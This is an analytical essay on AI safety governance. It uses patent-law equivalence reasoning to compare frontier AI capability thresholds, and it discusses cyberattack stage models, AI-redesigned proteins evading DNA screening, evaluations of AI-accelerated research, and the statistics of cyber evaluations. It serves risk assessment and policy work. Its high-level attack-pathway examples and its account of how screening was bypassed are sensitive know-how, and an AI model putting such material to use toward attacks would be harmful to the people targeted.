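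An assessor of an AI model is in a similar position, because the finding has already shown that the technique works. But obviousness should count for less with a threshold than with a patent. The patent requirement protects competitors who could not have recognised that a claim covered their product, whereas a route to mass harm is just as dangerous if experts need a week to see how it works. In that case, the company might reasonably restrict access while it seeks more evidence that the finding crosses the threshold.

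The third question transfers better. Drafters sometimes choose a limit deliberately, and an assessor shouldn't reason it away. In the wording that Anterola and colleagues quote, OpenAI's High threshold covers automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, while the second condition for Critical concerns novel attack strategies against "hardened" ones. The two levels call for different safeguards, and an assessor who treated every reasonably hardened target as hardened would erase part of the distinction between them. The word "about" in Anthropic's "about five times the cost" allows more flexibility.

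### Techniques invented after the threshold

Warner-Jenkinson had argued for limiting equivalents to those disclosed in the patent. A milder proposal would have limited them to substitutes known when the patent was issued. The Supreme Court rejected both. It reasoned that what skilled people know about a substitute is only evidence of how similar two things are. Because the comparison involves the allegedly infringing product, that knowledge should be judged as of the time of infringement.

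British courts reach much the same result less directly. They imagine a reader at the patent's priority date, usually the date of the first application, who knows that the variant works even if it depends on a later development. The UK Supreme Court accepted that this reader would be less likely to find an unforeseeable variant obvious. It also saw no reason why a variant should avoid infringement just because it was inventive, so someone can patent an improvement and still infringe the earlier patent.

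For AI thresholds, the case for using the later date is stronger. People write these thresholds to cover models that don't exist yet, and much of their worry is that a model will find a method nobody foresaw. If equivalence were judged as of the day a company published its policy, the most surprising findings would be the easiest to exclude. A finding can therefore be technically new in every respect and still cross an existing threshold.

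There is also no single date here that corresponds to the date of infringement. A patent owner can object to each new sale, and a company likewise keeps offering a model long after its release tests. If a technique published in March makes a model released in January far better at attacking networks, the January assessment is no longer enough to decide whether the model crosses the threshold. Some dates in the threshold can still stay fixed, such as the baselines in OpenAI's biological threshold and in CB-2, because they define what help to subtract and don't limit which new forms of help can count.

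Late judgement can be unfair to people who had no warning. The jury found that Warner-Jenkinson had not infringed intentionally but still awarded Hilton Davis a fifth of the damages it had sought. The unfairness is smaller for a company that discovers its model has crossed a threshold, because it can usually add safeguards from then on. But it would be similarly unfair if a regulator fined the company for the months before anyone knew the technique.

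### From elements to stages

The wording of a threshold doesn't always separate the things an attacker needs, so it can help to treat each stage of the risk pathway as an element instead. Two findings are then candidates for equivalence if they help the attacker through the same stage, whatever the test reports call them. Each stage also has a chance of success, which people can measure when they disagree about what is substantial.

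In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start from a harmful event and work backwards to the steps it requires. If every step has to succeed, they multiply the chances of success at each step to get the chance of the whole attack, as in the earlier biological example.

Sometimes an attacker has several ways through a stage. Anterola and colleagues, for example, allow for entry to a network by phishing (tricking someone with a fake message) or by exploiting a software flaw. The stage then fails only if every route fails. If the routes succeed or fail independently, its chance of success is:

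p = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₘ)

Here each r is the chance that one route works.

In this invented example, a criminal group wants to hold a company's data to ransom. It has a 0.5 chance of getting into the network, a 0.2 chance of then gaining administrator control, a 0.5 chance of reaching the backup copies and a 0.3 chance of locking the data before anyone intervenes. Multiplying these gives the group a 0.015, or 1.5%, chance of completing all four steps.

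Testers report three findings about a new model. In finding A, the model improves the software attack that the group already uses to gain administrator control, which raises the chance of success at stage two from 0.2 to 0.6. In finding B, the model doesn't change that attack but adds another way to gain the same control, by deceiving the company's help desk, and this works half the time. The old route fails 80% of the time and the new one 50%, so both fail 40% of the time and the stage's chance of success is again 0.6. In finding C, the model speeds up the final stage and raises its chance of success to 0.9.

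| Findings available | Stage two | Stage four | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.135 |

Each finding triples the group's chance on its own, so the size of the effect doesn't distinguish them. Once the group has A, adding B raises its chance by only a third, because a second way to gain administrator control helps only when the first fails. Adding C instead triples the chance again. A and B are therefore substitutes at one stage, while C is a separate hazard of equal size.

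Suppose the company's threshold is a 10% chance of success. A and C each fall well below it, but together they exceed it. Murray and colleagues note that a capability may cause little concern alone and much more in combination with another. So the company can use the element-by-element rule to sort the findings, but it has to consider them together when deciding whether they cross the threshold. Patent courts routinely consider elements together, since they look for all of them in one product.

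The figures for A with B assume that the two routes fail independently. B would add less if both routes tended to fail against the same well-defended companies, and more if they failed against different ones. At the extremes, the chance of success at stage two would be 0.6 or 1, and the chance of the whole attack succeeding would be 0.045 or 0.075. Murray and colleagues also describe routes that exclude each other, because using one would expose the attacker or otherwise rule out the rest. A group that could make only one attempt at stage two would choose A, so B would add nothing. In all these cases, the attack is still much less likely to succeed with A and B than with A and C.

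How finely the analyst divides the attack matters more. If the analyst split "gain administrator control" into "find a software flaw" and "exploit the flaw", the help-desk deception would fit neither stage and would look like a new hazard. Murray and colleagues generally stop dividing when an expert can estimate each step, and they leave out steps an attack doesn't need. They warn that smaller steps are easier to estimate but can miss real routes that an expert judging the larger step would have considered. The analyst should define the stages before seeing the findings, for the same reason that a judge interprets a patent claim before looking at the product.

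There is some evidence that experts can judge such estimates sensibly. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three, but this was only one person reviewing one type of attack. In a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, and their models indicated uplift from the AI systems of the time in seven. The estimated help was greatest with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though it varied a great deal within each. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Estimates this rough may be good enough to show that A and B belong together and C apart, but not whether an attack's true chance was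 9% or 11%.

The list of routes may also be incomplete. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that traditional engineering methods assume analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail. This is far harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a nuclear reactor. They found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, although the EU's Code of Practice tells companies to use state-of-the-art methods. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues left out the term that would normally stand for unlisted routes. When a new technique appears, the analyst has to add it as a route and recalculate.

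### Which differences in technique matter

In the invented example, A attacks software and B deceives people. A patent court would probably call those different ways of gaining control, and might find no equivalence. That distinction makes sense for patents, because a competitor who finds a truly different way to do something has usually contributed something of value. There is no similar reason to reward a new method of committing a crime, so when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, a difference in technique should matter only if it changes the danger or what can be done about it.

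The way the group gains administrator control can change the danger at later stages. Suppose that deceiving the help desk always raises an alarm, which cuts the chance of locking the data from 0.3 to 0.1. The group tries its old software attack first and turns to the help desk only if that fails. Finding B now gives the whole attack a chance of 0.025 instead of 0.045, so it is no longer equal to A even though it gives the same chance of administrator control. An assessor who compared the findings only at stage two would miss this difference. Jackson and colleagues warn that simpler risk models can leave out this kind of dependence between stages.

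The technique can also change who is able to attack. For example, A might require a skilled operator to direct the model, while anyone with a telephone could use B. Many more groups could then attempt B, even with the same chance of success per attempt. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts separately from the chance of success. If a threshold specifies the actor, as CB-1 does with people who have basic technical training, a technique that only experts can use may not meet that condition, however well it works.

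Other differences can usually be ignored. The programming language of a model's attack code makes no difference to the victim. It also shouldn't matter that the model needed forty attempts, as long as an attacker could make that many and could tell which one had worked. The number would matter if failed attempts alerted the defenders.

### Asking whether one safeguard stops both

Because thresholds exist to trigger safeguards, a practical test is whether the safeguard that stops the capability described in one finding also stops the capability described in the other. If it doesn't, treating the findings as the same hazard could leave people exposed.

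A and B fail this test. Suppose a software maker fixes the flaw behind A, so that the old attack on administrator accounts again works only 20% of the time. If the model has given the group both A and B, the group's overall chance falls from 0.06 to 0.045, because the help desk can still be deceived. A company that had filed the two findings as one hazard might believe the chance had fallen back to 0.015, a third of the true figure. So a company can count A and B as the same help when deciding whether a threshold is crossed, and as different problems when deciding what to fix.

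The opposite answer is less informative. Suppose the company keeps its backups disconnected from the network, which lowers the chance of reaching them from 0.5 to 0.05. With A and B, the chance of a successful attack is now 0.006. With A and C it is 0.0135, also below the original figure. One safeguard has dealt with all three findings, but C is still a separate hazard. *Graver Tank* warns that "things equal to the same thing may not be equal to each other". If an employee leaves the backups connected one weekend, a group with A and C again has a 0.135 chance of success.

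A broad safeguard often stops several different hazards. Withdrawing a model from public use, for example, stops it from helping with cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud. Asking whether one safeguard would stop both findings is a better test when the safeguard acts on the particular stage where the model helps, as a software fix or training for help-desk staff does. Even then, only a "no" is strong evidence. If the answer is "yes", the assessor still has to compare the actor, the stage and the result.

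A "no" on the safeguard test can also mislead if the models are available on different terms. Monitoring may stop an attacker who uses a company's online service but not one who has downloaded a model's weights, even though the capability and the route to harm could be identical. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues treat release conditions as a separate part of their calculation, and an assessor should hold them constant before using the test.

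### A case from DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a version of this problem. Their screening software typically compares an order with known sequences of concern and flags a close match. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that existing screening tools did not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern.

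The researchers then developed and deployed patches. Horvitz reports in *The Paraphrase Project* that they worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies, and that updated software can flag proteins of concern even after such redesign. A later review, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026), reports a 97% detection rate after the patch. These results concern detection, but a redesigned protein is dangerous only if it still works. The improvement that Wittmann and colleagues report is in detecting the versions more likely to keep their natural function.

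If a redesigned toxin still works, the function-way-result test would normally treat it as equivalent to the original, because it harms the body in the same way and only the sequence has changed. The safeguard test would have separated the two before the patch, because screening caught the original and often missed the redesigned version. After the patch, it would group most redesigned toxins with their originals. Both tests are useful, because a company could have recognised the redesigned version as a known hazard and still needed to act quickly to close a gap in its protection.

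How long the repair will last is uncertain. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026) tested four patched tools on a further version of the problem. Two performed robustly without changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The researchers still urged the development of other approaches. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues for one such approach, which is to screen for what a sequence does. Screening by resemblance can flag harmless sequences because they come from a regulated organism, and it can miss hazardous ones that look like nothing on the list. Courts that kept to the words of a patent claim had the same two problems with Boyden's brake and the octagonal coal wagon.

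Screening by function requires someone to decide which functions are dangerous, and experts may disagree. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026) describes an attempt to settle this in advance. The researchers assembled 1.1 million test sequences and ran them through four screening systems, which already agreed on more than 80% of them. They then worked with stakeholders to write a shared rule for what to flag and used it to improve the classification of the test sequences. AI companies could do something similar with past capability findings by having assessors sort them separately, compare their answers, and spend most of their discussion on the cases where they disagree.

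## Matching thresholds written by different companies

Unlike the DNA screening researchers, AI companies have no shared rule for what to flag. Each company writes its own thresholds, so an assessor may need to know whether two thresholds mark the same danger. The test for reissued patents, which compares what each version covers, works here too. Two thresholds match if every finding that meets either one also meets the other. The quickest way to show that they don't match is to describe a finding that meets only one.

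In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and tried to derive minimums, or floors, that all three could accept. Any company could still set a stricter threshold. They argue that without a floor, a company with weak or unverifiable triggers pressures its competitors to match it.

Some of the wording the paper compares was already out of date. For Anthropic, the paper quotes versions 3.0 and 3.2, although version 3.4 took effect twelve days before the paper's date. Anthropic's current policy has the same wording for CB-1, the lower biological and chemical threshold, but different wording for CB-2 and the threshold for automated research. For Google DeepMind, the paper quotes version 3.0, from September 2025, instead of version 3.1, which has lower "tracked" levels. The OpenAI text it quotes is still the latest.

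### Who is helped, to do what, compared with what

| Threshold | Who is helped | To do what | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not specified | Automate complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | Carry out high-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
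| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices | Create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, biological and chemical | Actors with low to medium resources | Add expected harm at severe scale in reference scenarios | Harm must be additional, but no date given |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential, and deploy them | None stated |

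Anterola and colleagues think the two cyber thresholds describe roughly the same harm, but note that a model could meet OpenAI's without meeting Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow. Suppose a model can automate complete attacks on the networks of small firms, but few criminals would bother because each attack earns so little. The model would meet OpenAI's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's. A model that only made phishing much cheaper might add enough harm to meet Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's, depending on whether OpenAI's assessors decide that cheap phishing removes a "bottleneck" to cyberattacks.

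The biological thresholds look more alike, and Anterola and colleagues treat all three as covering people with limited skills who want to use known agents. But Google DeepMind describes the actor by resources, while the other two companies describe the actor by skill. A trained virologist working alone with little money is a low-resourced actor but not a novice. A model that helps only such people could meet Google DeepMind's threshold without meeting CB-1. A model that helps novices create a known agent but not spread it could meet OpenAI's threshold but not CB-1, which includes deployment.

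The baseline can also decide the outcome. A company that measured against today's freely available models would find much less uplift than one using OpenAI's 2021 baseline, even if the rest of its wording were identical to OpenAI's.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues convert thresholds about ability and thresholds about harm into expected harm per year so that the two can be compared. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had already argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that thresholds expressed as risk can measure different dangers in the same units, such as deaths or dollars, so that companies allocate their safety effort consistently.

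For each kind of attack, the calculation multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm from a success. The model is responsible only for the increase over the baseline:

additional harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks the values with AI and 0 the values without it. The analyst adds up the increases for all kinds of attack, then multiplies the total by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own service, lower for tighter access, and higher for published weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its protections.

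For ransomware attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume that without AI there are 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at an average cost of $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these would succeed. Those 3,000 extra successes would cost $12 billion.

The $12 billion figure assumes that the model doesn't help existing attackers. If it also raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, the full formula would give $32 billion. The 60% is uncertain too. It is based on a test in which the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't directly measure success against real companies. When they estimate the same chance stage by stage, they get 8.4%, which would cut the $12 billion to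 about $1.7 billion. They don't resolve the discrepancy.

The total for all kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year with public access. The inputs vary a great deal in quality:

- The overall baseline of $500 billion a year comes from a separate published estimate of global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
- The six completions in ten attempts are a measured result.
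- The division of the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack is the authors' own, and they chose the numbers so that they would add up to the total.
- The increases in the number of attempts, and most of the success rates with AI, are also their own estimates.
- So are all the adjustments for release conditions.

The paper compares its results with $1 billion, the figure for property damage in California's SB 53. The comparison is rough because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while the paper's results are yearly totals of many small ones. The estimate for public access is far above $1 billion even if the cybercrime baseline is only $100 billion. The estimate for vetted users is $0.32 billion, but it would exceed $1 billion if the guessed release adjustments were too low by a factor of four. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

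A more basic problem with using the dollar figure to place a threshold is that it can't separate the three models, whose estimates are all about fifty times the reference or more. Anterola and colleagues estimate $55.9 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack twice in ten attempts, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completes it. Most of each total comes from phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms, where the increases are guesses that don't depend on the simulated attack.

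Two dangers aren't the same just because they cause equal harm. In findings A and C of the invented ransomware example, email fraud adds an estimated $15 billion in harm, close to the $12 billion for ransomware against large companies, but the two need different defences. Once an assessor knows what a danger is, expected harm is useful for deciding how much it matters. It also makes disagreements more specific, because two companies that give different totals can find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers, their success rate or the damage.

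### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber floor on the simulated attack rather than the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole attack at a rate clearly above zero, with a fixed computing budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). No model from before 2026 had completed it. The rule has to fix the budget because models get further with more computing, and the researchers who built the simulation saw no sign of a limit.

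Two releases in April show the difference a shared floor would have made. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability when it released the model on 23 April. It added safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published the results.

Mythos Preview had come out sixteen days earlier and did better on the same simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it independently. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and developed five novel exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. It also found, without human direction, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker run code remotely. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the model met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the results did not trigger anything in its policy.

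Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway, so comparing only the policies would give the wrong idea of how it treated the model. But OpenAI had published in advance which abilities would oblige it to act, so outsiders could check its decision against that standard, while with Anthropic they could only see what the company chose to do. SB 53 doesn't fill that gap because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling below a minimum standard shared with other developers.

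Under the proposed floor, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards. The floor wouldn't have shown which model was more dangerous, though, and a test soon stops being informative once every leading model passes it. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest higher levels for discovering vulnerabilities without human help and for complete attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's Critical level covers similar abilities, but the team found no equivalent in the other two frameworks.

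### Similar wording without a shared test

The companies' lower biological thresholds have similar wording, but this does little to establish whether they describe the same hazard. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1. Later that year, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, while stating that it lacked definitive evidence. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. These judgments don't prove that the thresholds differ, because they concern different models. They could also reflect different standards of proof, since Anthropic and OpenAI both acted as a precaution.

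A shared measurement would help to separate these explanations. The parties in *Warner-Jenkinson* disagreed about equivalence, but they could both measure pH. Nobody has a comparable measure for "significantly help" or "meaningful counterfactual assistance", so two companies can use the same phrase and still set their thresholds at different amounts of help. If both run the same test under the same conditions, an outsider can at least see which model did better.

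The closest thing in biology is a set of trials in which Anthropic compares people working with and without a model. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on their written protocols as those working without a model, and participants using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat a ratio of 2 as a warning sign. It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and that Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be noise. Other companies haven't adopted the method, and outsiders can't repeat it.

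For this reason, Anterola and colleagues don't propose a biological floor that anyone could apply today. They say one would need evidence that a model greatly raises the chance of success at the stages where projects now fail, such as obtaining materials, preparing an agent and delivering it. Much of the current testing covers planning and other knowledge-based work. There are also too few real attacks to check any estimate against, so most of the numbers would have to come from expert judgement. Their expected-harm formula has the same form in biology as in cyber, but they put no values into it.

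If a shared test leaves out a step that matters, every company that relies on it will miss the same danger. Keeping each threshold's wording alongside the test lets assessors judge whether the test still covers the right thing.

### Double speed for a year, or five times for three months

Automated AI research gives the clearest case of two thresholds that look different but may be equivalent. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI progress at double the normal rate, which it defines as two years' progress in one. OpenAI's threshold concerns developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that "equivalent progress" took in 2024, with that pace sustained for "several months". OpenAI's example is making a step as large as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. Anterola and colleagues argue that the two thresholds require the same amount of additional progress.

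To see why, let r be the normal yearly rate of progress, and suppose a company works at k times that rate for t years. If ability grows exponentially from a starting level C, it reaches C × e^(krt), compared with C × e^(rt) at the normal rate. Dividing one by the other gives the extra progress:

e^(krt) ÷ e^(rt) = e^((k − 1)rt)

If ability grows in a straight line, the company reaches C + krt instead of C + rt, and the extra progress is the difference:

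(C + krt) − (C + rt) = (k − 1)rt

For a given r, the extra progress in both cases depends only on (k − 1) × t. For Anthropic's threshold, k is 2 and t is one year, so the result is 1. For OpenAI's, k is 5 and t is m months (m/12 years), so the result is 4 × m/12, or m/3. The two are equal when m is 3.

The same comparison can be made in months. A year at double speed produces 24 months of normal progress, a gain of 12 months. Three months at five times normal speed produce 15 months of normal progress, also a gain of 12 months.

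The match depends on reading "several months" as three. If it means four, OpenAI's threshold requires 20 months' worth of progress in 4 months, which is 16 extra months of progress instead of 12. OpenAI's wording gives no reason to prefer three over four.

The derivation also assumes that both companies start from the same normal rate of progress. OpenAI uses the 2024 rate, while Anthropic's version 3.0 used the average for 2018 to 2024. If progress in 2024 was, say, one and a half times as fast as that average, an extra year at OpenAI's rate equals a year and a half at Anthropic's.

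Anthropic has since changed its baseline. Version 3.2 used the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 requires double that rate and also double the fastest sustained rate observed before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. Continued progress must also now seem likely to accelerate further, whereas the older version required only that it could. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross than the one Anterola and colleagues analysed.

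A company can meet one threshold without the other, even when the extra progress is equal. A company that runs at five times normal speed for three months and at normal speed for the rest of the year makes 24 months' progress in 12, so it also achieves Anthropic's doubling. Running at a steady double speed produces the same progress without ever reaching five times normal speed. Anterola and colleagues therefore chose five times normal speed for at least three months as the common floor. Any company that would respond to a doubling should already accept that floor.

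The faster case may also be more dangerous. The same extra year of progress arrives in three months instead of twelve, which leaves less time to fix software, train monitoring systems or understand the new model.

### Measuring Mythos Preview against the floor

Anterola and colleagues applied their floor to Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later, an increase of about 43.6 points a year. They based the normal rate on the improvement from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year.

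43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.66

The result is well below 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach 5. Measured only from Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, the ratio rises to 3.29, but the floor requires at least three months. An online analysis of the same release, *over eight months of progress in two*, suggests a faster jump, though it would still be a short burst. The analysis estimates that Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take people 87 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

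However, the ratio of 2.66 is above Anthropic's multiple of two. It covers less than five months and doesn't show that AI caused the improvement, so it isn't enough to conclude that Anthropic's threshold was crossed. But the choice of floor clearly affects the outcome.

### The evidence from November

Better evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would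 not have surprised them.

The capabilities index gave an estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, when progress doubled, AI alone would have sped it up about 1.8 times, and other causes would account for the rest. Anthropic's wording allows for this, because it requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

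Anthropic's position changed over the autumn. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic was less sure and considered it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

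In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

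Anthropic could rely on expectations because its threshold applies when the company observes or expects a doubling. OpenAI's threshold describes an acceleration that a model is already causing, and the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's describes a model that has been used to accelerate development. So one company could be over its threshold because of a forecast, while another with the same forecast would have to wait for the acceleration to happen.

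The table applies each wording to a company that has run at about double speed for a year, mostly because of AI.

| Threshold | Speed required | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Double | Observed or expected | Yes, if the doubling is also measured against Anthropic's baselines and seems likely to lead to more |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times, for several months | Observed | No |
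| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Observed | Probably |
| Proposed common floor | Five times, for at least three months | Observed | No |

OpenAI's threshold applies to OpenAI, but on METR's figures Anthropic's progress would not have met it, since even the high figure of 3 is below the required 5. METR's baseline differs from OpenAI's, but 1.9 times METR's baseline would equal five times the 2024 rate only if progress in 2024 was just 38% as fast as that baseline. A yearly average of 1.9 could include three months at five times the normal rate, but the other nine months would then have had to be slower than normal.

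Anthropic clarified that it meant progress, not researchers' productivity, and the difference is large. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work roughly tenfold to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments, which AI doesn't speed up in the same way. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Another company that set its threshold at doubled productivity could cross it long before overall progress had doubled.

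Outsiders also have trouble applying the common floor because companies use models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in speed. Recent internal models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model becomes available internally, but they use the public release date instead because companies don't always disclose the earlier one. They acknowledge that a company could delay a release to stay under the floor.

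The derivation suggests another possible floor, though the paper doesn't propose it. A regulator could set the floor at one extra year of normal progress, however quickly a company gains it. On the paper's figures, Mythos Preview represented about 0.6 of an extra year. METR's estimate of 1.9 times normal speed, sustained for a full year, comes to 0.9 of an extra year, which would have put Anthropic close to this floor instead of far below a fivefold one. The rule would need a time window, since a company running only 10% faster than normal would also gain an extra year after ten years.

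## Comparing results from different tests

A shared test can replace an argument about wording only if everyone runs it the same way. Even two results from the same test at the same institute may not be comparable.

One example is the simulated attack behind the proposed cyber floor, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs on a small network with no active defenders. The model starts with access to the network. In early May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

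Anterola and colleagues list 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview, which combines an earlier result for one model with a later result for the other. The results published together are 2 for GPT-5.5 and 3 for Mythos Preview in one set, and 3 and 6 in the other.

### What has to stay the same

The first thing to check is whether the results are for the same version of a model, since a company can improve a model without renaming it. The tasks also have to match. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite, while Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Mythos Preview's 73% came from expert-level hacking exercises in its first evaluation, so comparing that figure with GPT-5.5's 71.4% would reverse the ranking.

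The computing budget can affect a score as much as the model does. On the attack range, each tenfold increase in tokens adds a roughly constant amount to performance, and Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens. Their table includes models run on different budgets. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with 100 million. A 59% gain would bring GPT-4o only to 2.7 steps, so the difference in budget explains little of that gap, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

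AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, and that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. Two models that tie under the cap might therefore differ a lot without it. A fixed budget is right for comparing models, but to decide whether a model crosses a threshold, testers need to know what it can do with as much computing as a serious attacker could afford.

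Scores also depend on the tools a model is given. A scaffold is the software that lets a model run commands and work through a long task. AISI uses a simple one and expects better ones to raise scores. Safeguards can lower scores, because a refusal counts as a failure. If one company tests a model with its refusals removed and another tests the version it sells to the public, the safeguards account for part of the gap in scores. For example, OpenAI's special-access results for Astra aren't directly comparable with another company's results for an ordinary account.

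Finally, testers should set the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise they can stop when the result suits them, or report the best ten attempts out of thirty.

### Two of ten against six of ten

Even with every condition matched, ten attempts per model give little evidence about whether the models differ. The mixed pair has the widest gap, 2 of 10 versus 6 of 10, so it offers the best chance of detecting a difference.

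Fisher's exact test starts by supposing that the models are equally capable. There were 8 completions in 20 attempts, and if the models don't differ, any 8 of the 20 were equally likely to succeed. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 attempts from 20. In 10,695 of them, GPT-5.5 gets two completions or fewer. By symmetry, Mythos Preview gets two or fewer in another 10,695. The two-sided p-value is the share of outcomes at least this lopsided:

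p = (10,695 + 10,695) ÷ 125,970 ≈ 0.17

Equally capable models would produce a gap this wide about one time in six. The properly matched pairs give even weaker evidence of a difference.

| Results compared | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Fisher's p | 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.00 | −21 to +39 percentage points |
| Later | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.37 | −6 to +57 |
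| Mixed | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.17 | +4 to +64 |

The intervals use Newcombe's method, which suits small samples. The mixed pair's interval can exclude zero even though its p-value is well above 0.05, because Newcombe's approximation differs from Fisher's exact calculation and a 90% interval is narrower than the usual 95% one.

A p-value of 0.17 does not show that the models are equally capable. If their true completion rates were 20% and 60%, a very large difference, Fisher's test with ten attempts per model would give a p-value below 0.05 only about a quarter of the time. A company that wanted two models to look alike could run too few trials to tell them apart.

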